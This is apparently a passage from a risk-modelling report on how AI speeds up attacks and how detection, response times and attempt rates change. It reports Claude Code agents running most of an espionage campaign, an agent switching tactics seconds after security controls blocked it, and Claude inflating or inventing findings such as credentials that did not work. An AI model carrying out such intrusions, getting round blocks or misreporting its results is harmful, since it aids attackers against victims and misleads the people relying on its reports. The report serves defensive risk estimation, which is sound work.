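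If an alarm responds to how fast an attacker works, speeding up can first raise and then lower the attacker's chance of staying undetected. Suppose an alarm detects half of all attackers who work at more than four times normal speed, and none of the others. The chance of staying undetected then rises from 20% at normal speed to 36% at four times that speed, but falls back to about 20% at ten times. A modeller with data only on modest speed-ups would not predict this fall.

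AI may add mistakes of its own. For instance, it may invent a password and cause a failed login that the attacker would not otherwise have made. But not every mistake by an attacker who uses AI comes from haste. Anthropic's report on misuse of its Claude AI models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a criminal who ran a large automated operation to collect stolen credentials and left several of his own access credentials exposed. The report does not say whether haste caused this mistake, and criminals made such mistakes before they had AI.

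### Acts that AI makes unnecessary

AI can also help an attacker stay hidden even when it saves no time. An attacker who needs advice or software may have to ask another person, who could refuse, tell others or be working with the FBI, as in the Fort Dix and Federal Reserve plots. An attacker who can get the same help from AI avoids that risk.

If AI removes two of the five acts and the plot takes as long as before, the chance of staying undetected rises from 20% to 28%, almost as much as if AI doubled the plot's speed. If AI removes the two acts and also doubles the speed, the chance is 41%. Some acts are much riskier than others, and removing one of those can help the attacker more than doubling the speed. Suppose that one of the five is a search for an accomplice, which gives the plot away 40% of the time, while q is still 15% for the other four. The chance of staying undetected is then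 14%, which rises to 21% if AI doubles the speed and to 23% if it removes the search instead.

Klein and colleagues found that attackers acting alone were also more likely to succeed, which fits the idea that accomplices are a risk. But Smith and colleagues point out that a lone attacker has to carry out every preparatory act personally, which may attract more attention than sharing the work would. AI cannot collect a parcel or scout a building for the attacker, so its effect on K should be greatest for computer crime. Anthropic reports that individuals have sustained computer crime campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

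A trial that measures only how long people take would miss this advantage. Researchers could also record how often participants need to ask another person for help, buy something or contact an outside organisation, with and without AI. They could use these counts to estimate the change in K.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Few published cases show how an attacker who relies heavily on AI is detected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes one. In mid-September, Anthropic discovered that a group had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, in attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

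Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second, then corrected the figure a day later. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from scouting a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task.

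These times show how little human work the attackers needed, but we cannot calculate a speed-up factor from them because Anthropic does not report how long the same work would have taken people without AI. Some of Claude's output also saved no time. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

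Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but doesn't specify the signal. If detection depended on how long the activity lasted, a faster campaign might have finished unnoticed. If it depended on the total number of suspicious requests, sending them faster would not have helped the attacker. If it depended on the number of requests per minute, speed would have made detection more likely. The pace did help investigators understand what they had found, since Anthropic cites it as proof that the AI was working autonomously and not just answering a person's questions.

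*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later study by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic, shows why the campaign might have been hard to recognise from a list of its actions. The researchers classified the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group used 30 attack techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts that the researchers considered low-risk used more than 30. The group stood out because its AI agent linked many stages of an attack with little human direction. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such automation, so the automation that speeds up an attack may also make the attacker easier to recognise.

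### Detection by AI providers

Using an AI model is an additional act that can expose an attacker, because the company that runs the model can notice the plot, often at an early stage when nobody else would. Of the 832 accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malicious software. An attacker can do this work at home, where neither the victim nor the police would normally see it. Only 6.5% had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, where the victim's security staff might notice.

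In the example, an attacker whom AI makes twice as fast and spares two of the five acts has a 41% chance of staying undetected. If the AI provider could also detect the misuse, and have every attacker it detected stopped, it would need to detect 52% of such attackers to bring the chance back to the baseline of 20%. It is not known whether any provider detects that many. All 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues belonged to people whom Anthropic had caught, through automated safeguards or investigations, so they don't show how many others it missed.

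Catching an account also does not necessarily stop the attacker. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days establishing the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Warning a victim may stop an intrusion, but a ban alone removes only the help of one model. The attacker can then continue at the baseline speed or use another company's model. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so it could not follow the attacker to another model. A model of annual risk should therefore not treat every ban as an interdiction.

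Even finding the right account can be difficult. Anthropic's 2026 report describes attackers who used access keys stolen from its customers, so their activity appeared to come from those customers. One political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. If a provider needs a certain amount of time to discover the theft, detection again depends partly on elapsed time, and a faster attacker can do more before losing access.

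Providers have no such opportunity when attackers run a model themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer receives no requests to examine and has no account to ban. The attacker may still have to buy or rent powerful computers, but many people do that for ordinary reasons. Software for directing AI agents through an attack is also publicly available, and Anthropic reports that this software reproduces much of what the 2025 espionage group had to build.

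A locally run model could therefore be more useful to an attacker even if it saved less time. Suppose it removes the same two acts but makes the plot only 1.5 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. The chance of staying undetected is then 36%, compared with 41% for the provider's model before counting the risk that the provider notices. If the provider identifies and stops more than about one in eight such attackers, an attacker is more likely to stay undetected with the slower local model. Better detection by providers would still protect against people who cannot run a capable model themselves, but for people who can, it could not reduce the risk below what open-weight models allow.

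## Whether defenders can respond before a fast attack finishes

Police who discover a plot months before launch usually have time to act on it. Once an attack is under way, defenders may have only hours or minutes, and an alarm is useless if they respond after the attacker has finished. Greater speed at this stage can therefore raise the success probability, p.

### Sensors, delays and guards

In the 1970s, engineers protecting nuclear sites had to work out whether guards would reach an intruder in time. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a method from Sandia Laboratories in the United States called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives its formulas and a version for pocket calculators.

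The analyst chooses one path to the target and lists the intruder's tasks in order, with the mean and standard deviation of the time each takes. Sensors along the path each have a probability of detecting the intruder. A detection leads to an alarm only if the message also reaches the guards, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. The guards then arrive in time if the intruder's remaining tasks take longer than their response. The method treats both times as independent and normally distributed, which gives

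chance of arriving in time = Φ((mean time remaining − mean response time)/s)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two times, and Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

In one example, a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through two locked doors and reaches a vital component after 10.6 minutes. The guards need four minutes on average to respond, and 90% of messages reach them.

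| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time remaining | Chance that guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera over the open ground | 30% | 7.6 minutes | almost 100% |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes | almost 0% |

The camera raises an alarm with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If it doesn't, the outer door sensor does with probability 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873, but the guards then arrive in time with probability only 0.13. The chance of interrupting the saboteur is therefore 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.13, or about 35%. The camera contributes far more than the two door sensors, even though it detects much less reliably, because it is the only one that reliably leaves the guards enough time.

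Security engineers call the last such sensor on a path the critical detection point. Slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory show how to find it by adding up task times backwards from the intruder's escape and comparing them with the response time. In the saboteur example, the critical detection point is the camera. If the guards could respond in two minutes instead of four, it would move to the outer door, and the chance of interruption would rise from 35% to 91%. Improving the camera's detection probability from 30% to 80% instead would raise the chance of interruption only to 75%.

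Bennett and Sasser also describe a thief who has to carry nuclear material back out of the building, which takes 15.2 minutes in all. The guards again need four minutes on average, and they interrupt the thief with probability 91%. The same formulas show what happens if either intruder works faster and the guards don't:

| Speed-up factor (c) | Saboteur interrupted | Thief interrupted |
|---|---|---|
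| 1 | 35% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 6% | 77% |
| 4 | 0% | 3% |

At twice the normal speed, the saboteur has 3.8 minutes of work left after passing the camera, slightly less than the guards need to respond. The thief still has 4.6 minutes left after the outer door, where detection is very likely. Each defence works well until the time left after its most useful sensor gets close to the guards' response time, and then its effectiveness drops sharply.

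These figures are probably optimistic. Guards may interrupt an intruder but fail to defeat them, and the method assumes that the guards can at least delay the intruder until reinforcements arrive. It also covers one path at a time, while a real intruder may choose the path with the weakest protection.

Computer intrusions, like physical ones, consist of tasks, chances of detection and a response. AI may speed up the computer tasks, though it can't help anyone climb a fence faster. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) assesses two methods for analysing combined cyber and physical security, using the probability of interruption as one measure.

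### Time-based security

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied similar reasoning to computer systems. His rule is that a defence works if

protection time > detection time + reaction time

Protection time is how long the defence holds up the attacker. Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop where the alarm goes off within a second and robbers expect the police two minutes later. Detection and reaction together take 121 seconds, so the shop's window must resist a hammer for longer than that. An ordinary window breaks at once and provides no protection time, however good the alarm is.

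Real detection times vary, so the rule has to give a probability. Suppose that defenders take 12 hours on average to detect an intruder, that this time is exponentially distributed, and that they always need another 20 hours to respond. An intrusion that would take L hours at the baseline takes L/c hours with AI. The defenders must detect it at least 20 hours before it ends, so they stop it in time with probability

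1 − e^(−(L/c − 20)/12)

if L/c is more than 20, and never otherwise. For L = 48 and c = 1, this is 1 − e^(−28/12), or 90%. If AI doubles the attacker's speed, the intrusion takes 24 hours and the probability falls to 1 − e^(−4/12), or 28%. At c = 2.4, the intrusion takes 20 hours and the defenders never stop it, even if they notice it in the first minute.

With 100 such intrusions a year and no other obstacles, successes rise from about 10 to 72 when attackers become twice as fast (c = 2), and to 100 when c reaches 2.4. A modeller who assumed AI left p unchanged would miss this tenfold increase in annual risk. But attackers who are already 2.4 times as fast gain nothing more against this defence by becoming ten times as fast, unless they use the time saved to launch more attacks.

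The sharp threshold comes from the assumption that the response always takes 20 hours. In practice, it may take two hours on a weekday morning and much longer on a holiday. If the response time also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 20 hours, the threshold becomes a slope:

| Intrusion lasts | Speed-up factor (c) | Stopped, response always 20 hours | Stopped, response 20 hours on average |
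|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 2 | 28% | 45% |
| 20 hours | 2.4 | 0% | 36% |
| 10 hours | 4.8 | 0% | 14% |
| 5 hours | 9.6 | 0% | 4% |

The same smoothing occurs when a model covers many organisations, some of which respond much faster than others. As attackers speed up, a single company may lose its defence almost at once, while the total for a country rises gradually.

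Speeding up an attack also has a smaller effect if harm builds up during the intrusion. Suppose the attacker copies data at a steady rate and the response always takes 20 hours. In a 48-hour intrusion, the defenders usually intervene before the end, but the attacker still gets 64% of the data on average. In a 24-hour intrusion, the attacker gets about 98%. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the expected loss by only 1.5, whereas it would multiply the loss by more than seven if the attack did no harm until it was complete.

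### Breakout time

Applying this to real intrusions requires knowing how long they take. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system accessed to another in the network. For criminal intrusions, the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, gives averages of 48 minutes from CrowdStrike's 2025 report and 1 hour 58 minutes from its 2018 report. The fall from 48 to 29 minutes corresponds to c = 48/29, or about 1.7.

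CrowdStrike used to advise defenders to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and remedy it within 60. A team that met the 60-minute target would have stopped the average intruder in the 2018 report before breakout, but would be too late to stop one who breaks out in 48 or 29 minutes. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's operations against attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

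Breaking out is an early step in most attacks, so a team that misses this deadline may still prevent serious harm. But it then has to deal with several computers instead of one, which probably slows the response.

Breakout times are also recorded only for intruders who reached a second system. As with plots that reach launch, slower attempts are more likely to be stopped before that point and left out of the data, so better defence could make attackers look faster even if their speed had not changed.

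### Time to data theft

For an attacker who wants to steal data, the time from first access to theft is a better measure of how long defenders have to respond. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on the company's investigations of more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. In the fastest cases, attackers stole data 72 minutes after first access, about four times as fast as a year earlier.

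According to KBI.Media's summary of the findings, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), these cases were the fastest 25% of intrusions, the earlier figure was 285 minutes, and the incidents took place between October 2024 and September 2025. The comparison doesn't cover the other three-quarters of intrusions. If AI mainly helped attackers who were already fast, the typical intrusion might have sped up much less than fourfold.

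Individual cases can be much shorter. CrowdStrike describes a 2025 intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that some simulated attacks with AI assistance took 25 minutes to reach data theft. A simulation shows what is possible under the chosen conditions, but not how often criminals achieve it.

### Dwell time

Median dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection, rose by contrast from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Google-owned Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who obtained IT jobs at foreign companies under false pretences. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the attacker groups it observed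 in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

The median could therefore rise even while criminals got faster. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes the two kinds of attacker as diverging, with criminals seeking immediate impact and spies seeking to stay hidden. If a spy wants to read a ministry's correspondence for a year, the attack has no set finishing point. Working faster lets the spy collect more before detection, but the attack doesn't depend on outpacing defenders over a few hours.

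Dwell time also doesn't show how long the attacker needed. A thief may copy everything on the first day and remain undetected for another two weeks. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victims learned of the attack from the attackers, who make contact to demand money. By then it was usually too late to stop the attack, so a short dwell time in these cases reflects a fast attack rather than good detection.

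### How far to trust the figures

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant sell protection against fast attacks and choose which statistics to publish. A 27-second record or a figure for the fastest quarter of cases attracts more attention than a typical case. Their samples consist of customers and victims who called for help, so they exclude undiscovered intrusions.

Outsiders cannot check most of the underlying data. CrowdStrike says that its research draws on proprietary intelligence and that a statistic may cover only part of the period studied. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that the company's annual threat hunting report used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard and now includes automated ones. An apparent trend between editions could partly reflect this change in what is counted.

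The figures also don't isolate the effect of AI. Mandiant found that the median time for one criminal group to pass its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of about 1,300. It fell because the groups cooperate better, and the first now often installs the second's tools during the initial break-in instead of selling the access later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of the investigations involved such a hand-off. The second group can also wait before using its tools, so the whole attack did not speed up by the same factor.

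Mandiant traces the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year breaches became a direct result of AI. Palo Alto Networks says AI is one cause of faster attacks, but also finds that wrong settings or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90% of its cases. The fall in breakout time up to 2025 is therefore good evidence that defenders have less time, but it does not reliably show how much of the change came from AI.

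### Intrusions run by AI agents

The evidence that AI speeds up attacks is stronger in 2026. Columbus reports that four attackers CrowdStrike traced between May and August all used Claude Code. When security controls blocked one attacker's agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation, it switched tactics 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes, it took five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network. CrowdStrike could study these agents because the attackers left their software in publicly accessible folders, so more careful attackers may be missing from the sample.

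Meyers estimates that an AI agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. This ratio doesn't measure how much faster the agent completes an attack, because it may need more commands than a skilled person for the same task, and many of them may achieve nothing. Amazon recorded an AI agent completing an entire attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, but the target was a decoy system set up to attract attackers.

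Microsoft reports that AI has shortened the stages after a break-in, including the search for passwords and the theft of data, from days to minutes (Coker, 2026). It sees greater speed and scale but no new methods of attack. A fall from two days to 30 minutes would mean c = 96. The defenders in the example always need 20 hours to respond, so they would already be too late once c passed 2.4, and any further speed-up would not change the outcome.

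An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, shows how much response time can matter. In September 2026, according to Columbus, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take control of its ticketing system, and AI agents carried out the rest. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the attack. By Schwartau's rule, only an attack lasting more than about 28 hours would have failed. Halving the response time would have saved 14 hours, far more than the 19 minutes saved by instant detection. The volunteers had to meet in person, so a company with security staff on duty all night should respond faster.

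### Automated response

Software can respond without waiting for a person, for example by cutting a computer off from the network, ending a user's session or cancelling a password. Sivesind concludes from the Unit 42 report that security teams should authorise AI systems to take such steps on their own. In the example, automation might cut the response from 20 hours to one. The next table also shows the effect of reducing the average detection time from 12 hours to one:

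| Intrusion lasts | Detection 12 hours, response 20 hours | Detection 12 hours, response 1 hour | Detection 1 hour, response 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 90% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 85% | almost 100% |
| 20 hours | 0% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 22% | 95% |
| 72 minutes | 0% | 2% | 18% |

A faster response restores most of the defence against day-long intrusions. It also makes it possible to stop a four-hour intrusion, but slow detection then becomes the main problem. Even the fastest defenders in the table rarely stop a 72-minute intrusion, because they must detect it within the first 12 minutes.

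The share of attacks that defenders stop depends on the attacker's speed relative to their own. If AI halves the intrusion time, the detection time and the response time, defenders still stop 90% of attacks. A 72-minute intrusion is 40 times as fast as a 48-hour one, so defenders could stop 90% of these faster attacks with an average detection time of 18 minutes and a response time of 30 minutes. The Dutch institute came close to that detection time but was far from that response time.

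Microsoft believes that attackers are gaining the benefits of AI before defenders do. If so, annual risk could rise sharply at first and then fall once defenders catch up, even if attackers never slow down. A model with one fixed value of p for the whole period would not show either change.

Defenders also gain little if AI speeds up only a small part of their response. Suppose the 20-hour response consists of two hours of analysis and 18 hours of waiting for staff or for a manager's permission. AI that makes the analysis ten times as fast saves only 1.8 hours. Allowing the software to act without permission could save the other 18. Palo Alto Networks often found that the evidence of an attack was already in the victim's records, but that staff lost time piecing it together from separate systems. AI could shorten that delay.

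Software that responds to alarms without waiting for human approval will also respond to false ones. If a company receives 200 false alarms a week, an analyst can dismiss each in a few minutes, but software that acts on all of them would interrupt 200 innocent users. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to shut down a hospital's computers. Defenders can limit the damage by automating only steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking a user to log in again, and letting people decide whether to disconnect a whole network. A fast attack may still finish before those people decide.

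Some defences don't require a response. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes an intrusion in which the attackers tried to plant hidden access routes by changing the files that configure the company's cloud systems. A control that protected those files blocked the changes, although the attackers succeeded elsewhere. Such a control does not depend on reaction time, so doubling the attacker's speed does not weaken it unless the attacker can use the time saved to find a way round it.

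## When faster preparation leads to more attempts

If AI halves the time it takes to prepare an attack, each attacker could attack twice as often, but the total number of attacks need not double. In the long run, the total depends on how many people become attackers and how often each of them attacks before stopping:

attempts per year = new attackers per year × attempts per attacker over a whole career

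An attacker's career lasts from the start of their first preparation until arrest or some other end. Faster preparation has a lasting effect on the attempt rate, λ, only if it changes the number of new attackers per year or the average number of attempts per career. In the examples below, four new attackers start every year, with or without AI, and AI cuts the average preparation from 12 months to 6.

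### One-time attackers

If nobody stops any one-time attackers, four people start each year and four attack each year, however long they prepare.

Halving the preparation time only brings attacks forward. In a simple example, every attacker who starts on or after 1 January uses AI and needs exactly six months instead of twelve. Those who started the previous year still launch their four attacks between January and December, and the attackers using AI launch two more from July onwards. That year has six attacks, and every later year has four again. The two extra attacks equal the four new attackers a year multiplied by the half-year saved, so even instant preparation, which saves a full year, could add only four attacks, all in the first year.

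A gradual fall in preparation time spreads the extra attacks over a longer period. If it fell by three months a year for two years, there would be five attacks in each of those years and four a year afterwards. An analyst who saw the rise from four to five might mistake it for a permanent change. An attack that comes sooner can still do more harm, for example if the target was about to improve its security.

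The result changes if the police stop some plots. Suppose that the detection rate δ equals the completion rate μ at the baseline, so that half of all plots reach launch. Doubling μ raises that share to two thirds, because more plots launch before the police detect them. Attacks then rise by a third, from 2 a year to about 2.7, and remain at that level.

Shorter preparation might also increase the number of new attackers by attracting people who would never have spent a whole year on an attack.

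### Repeat attackers

Many ransomware criminals attack repeatedly. Ransomware is software that makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays, and its developers often let other criminals, called affiliates, use it for a share of the ransom. In their work on cyber risk, Murray and colleagues cite two affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit who pleaded guilty in the United States. Each had carried out at least 12 successful attacks, one over three years and the other over two.

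Suppose each repeat attacker makes one attempt a year on average, and the police catch each one at a constant rate of 0.2 per year, no matter how often they attack. The average career then lasts five years and includes five attempts. With four new attackers a year, 20 are active at any time and they make 20 attempts a year. If AI halves the preparation time, careers still last five years but include ten attempts, so the total doubles to 40 a year. These figures assume that attackers complete preparations at a constant rate. If each preparation took a fixed time, the total would rise slightly more, by a factor of 2.1, because an arrest would interrupt less unfinished work.

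Now suppose that attackers risk arrest only when they make an attempt, and that one attempt in five leads to arrest. An attacker still makes five attempts on average, but speed no longer affects that number. At two attempts a year, the average career lasts two and a half years instead of five. The number of active attackers eventually falls from 20 to 10, so together they still make 20 attempts a year.

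It takes years to reach that point. When AI arrives, 20 attackers are active, and their combined rate immediately rises to 40 attempts a year. They make about 36 attempts in the first year, and after five years the rate is still about 23 a year. The transition adds 50 attempts in all. Next year's risk is almost as high in this case as it would be if attempts doubled permanently, and the two cases would be hard to distinguish from early data.

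Real attackers probably risk arrest both from each attempt and from the passage of time. If each source accounts for half of all arrests, doubling preparation speed multiplies the long-run number of attempts by 1.33, the same as for one-time attackers with δ = μ.

### Limits other than time

Money, rather than time, may limit how many attempts an attacker makes. A group with time for six attempts a year and money for eight would make eight if AI halved its preparation time, although it would then have time for twelve. A group that could afford only six would still make six. Halving the work would let a group afford more attempts if it spends most of its money on people's work, but not if it spends it on equipment or stolen passwords.

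The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) expects the medium-term effect of AI on systemic cyber risk to depend on access to the most advanced tools, the computing power to run them and economic incentives. An attacker who saves preparation time but has to pay for a lot of computing may therefore be limited by computing costs instead of preparation time.

Some attacks need a component that is hard to find. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread from computer to computer and destroy data. GovAI finds that the main bottleneck is "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without any action by the user. AI that found such an exploit could add many attempts, but halving the time needed to write the rest of the worm would add few if attackers still lacked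 one.

GovAI also models attackers' willingness separately from their capability. A criminal who is satisfied with last year's income may take the saved time off instead of attacking more often. In two of SaferAI's scenarios, a state secretly prepares to cut off part of another country's electricity in a future crisis. Preparing faster gives that state the option sooner but doesn't create more crises in which to use it.

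The next table compares the long-run results. The last column gives the extra attempts, above those expected at the new long-run rate, that occur while the number of active attackers adjusts.

| Attackers | Attempts per year at the baseline | Attempts per year in the long run with preparation halved | Lasting factor | Additional attempts, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time, never interdicted | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
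| One-time, δ = μ at the baseline | 2 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 0.4 |
| Repeat, constant rate of arrest | 20 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeat, arrest only through attempts | 20 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| Short of money, targets or willingness | varies | little change | about 1 | few |

### SaferAI's ransomware estimate

To use this table, a modeller has to know which kind of attacker is involved and what limits their attempts. Few researchers have tried to quantify this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, outlines two quantitative approaches. One is from SaferAI, which applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in December 2025.

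In the simplest scenario, an amateur with up to $1,000 tricks a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account. In others, small groups steal data using purchased passwords, or collect passwords to sell to other criminals. Groups of about ten people overload a bank's website, or hold a small or large company to ransom. States prepare to sabotage a small or large electricity network, and a top espionage unit steals missile and aircraft designs. Each model multiplies attackers, attempts, success probability and harm.

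Murray and colleagues publish the calculation for ransomware against small businesses in detail. At the baseline, the most likely values give

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

This comes to about 128 successful attacks a year. The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step that can fail, such as breaking in (60%), running malicious software (50%) and gaining higher access rights (70%). Recovery costs make up about $650,000 of the $0.8 million. The ransom averages $165,000 per successful attack because only about 30% of victims pay.

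The researchers had no direct data on failed attempts, so they estimated the 200 in three ways. For one estimate, they assumed that six people in a ten-person group work on attacks. They also assumed that half of the attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. They rounded the average of 4.25 days up to five, or one working week, so six people could make six attempts a week. They thought that a group of ten would struggle to manage so many and that some members would have to wait for others, so they assumed three a week, or about 150 a year.

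The second estimate uses reports of three to four successful attacks per criminal per year. If about 10% of attempts succeed, a ten-person group would need about 350 attempts a year. The third estimate starts from the income the group may expect. The group would need 400 attempts a year to collect one ransom a month if 10% of attacks succeed and 30% of those victims pay. The researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the first estimate.

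Under these assumptions, if AI halved the work per attempt, six people could make 12 attempts a week instead of six. But the group already makes only three, and it would make more only if AI also reduced the waiting or made the attacks easier to manage. A formula that divided 200 by half the preparation time would wrongly predict twice as many attempts.

The other possible limits seem less important for this kind of group. The researchers found no shortage of targets, since there are tens of millions of small businesses and many are slow to fix security flaws. They put software and equipment costs at thousands of dollars a month and assumed that the ransomware's developer takes a share of any ransom paid, so a failed attempt costs little. The group would probably also like more income, since 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% success probability and payment by 30% of victims, bring in only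 about four ransoms, far fewer than the twelve in the third estimate.

### What the experts and the simulated experts estimated

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The nine considered only the small-business ransomware scenario, which cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

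The questions described AI by the hardest task it could complete in one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For example, an expert might estimate how many attempts a ransomware group would make with AI that could find a particular BountyBench flaw and all the easier ones. The researchers assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates don't account for the developers' safeguards.

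The simulated experts for all nine scenarios were five roles that the researchers gave to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets, were:

| | Baseline | AI as of October 2025 | AI that completes all the benchmark tasks |
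|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Number of groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |

Raising only the number of attempts in the baseline calculation would increase the expected loss from $102 million to about $110 million at the first AI level and $128 million at the second. The number of groups rose by a larger percentage than the number of attempts at both levels. Attempts per attacker were not the largest driver in any of the nine scenarios, but no other factor was consistently the largest.

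The uncertainty is far greater than these differences. For AI as of October 2025, 90% of simulated total annual losses fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion.

Some of the estimated changes are also artefacts. In the espionage scenario, AI as of October 2025 appears to reduce all four factors. The simulated experts expected AI tools to cause some friction, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This lowered the averages where the baseline included a small chance of very high values. A small fall in estimated attempts is therefore poor evidence that AI would make attackers less active.

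### Would attackers use the time saved?

The human experts who expected more attempts argued that ransomware groups spend most of their time on technical work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and that AI could do much of it. The simulated experts added that AI could automate the search for targets and give every member of the group technical knowledge, so that several attacks could proceed at once. This matters because, in the baseline, the difficulty of managing many attacks limits the group to three a week.

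The experts who expected little change asked whether groups would want to attack so much more often. More attacks might attract attention and make an arrest more likely. The simulated experts also mentioned the work of checking the AI's output and managing the tools. They mostly agreed that less capable AI would bring modest gains, but disagreed more as its assumed capability grew.

The two sides have different rows of the table in mind. If technical work determines how often groups can attack, and arrests don't depend on the number of attempts, groups should make nearly as many extra attempts as the time saved allows. If each attempt carries its own risk of arrest, groups may choose not to attack more often, or they may do so and be caught sooner.

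SaferAI's calculation treats the number of groups and the attempts per group as independent, so it cannot account for more frequent attempts shortening a group's career. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 leads to the arrest of the whole group. A group that makes 200 attempts a year then lasts five years on average. If AI doubled its attempts to 400, the calculation would give an annual loss of $204 million. But groups would last only two and a half years. If the same number of new groups formed each year, the number of active groups would eventually fall from ten to five, and the loss would return to $102 million. For the first year or two, $204 million would be the better estimate.

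The experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new groups. Some thought the main obstacle for a would-be affiliate was getting accepted. LockBit, for example, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could start on their own with old, publicly available ransomware code. Some experts countered that a group needs a reputation before victims will take its threats seriously. If the sceptics are right, the inflow of new attackers stays roughly constant, as in the examples above.

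Groups may also use greater speed to avoid detection instead of attacking more often. Murray and colleagues cite the security company Secureworks, which reported that the average time ransomware groups spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought that criminals were choosing simpler and quicker operations because defenders had become better at noticing the early signs of an attack. If so, working faster would raise each attempt's chance of success, even if the group launched no more attacks.

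### How low the simulated estimates may be

The rise in attempts, from 200 to 215 or 250, may be small because the simulated experts gave low estimates. In the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or attempts, were up to 70% lower. If the largest gap applied to attempts, a simulated estimate of 250 would correspond to a human estimate of about 830, more than four times the baseline of 200.

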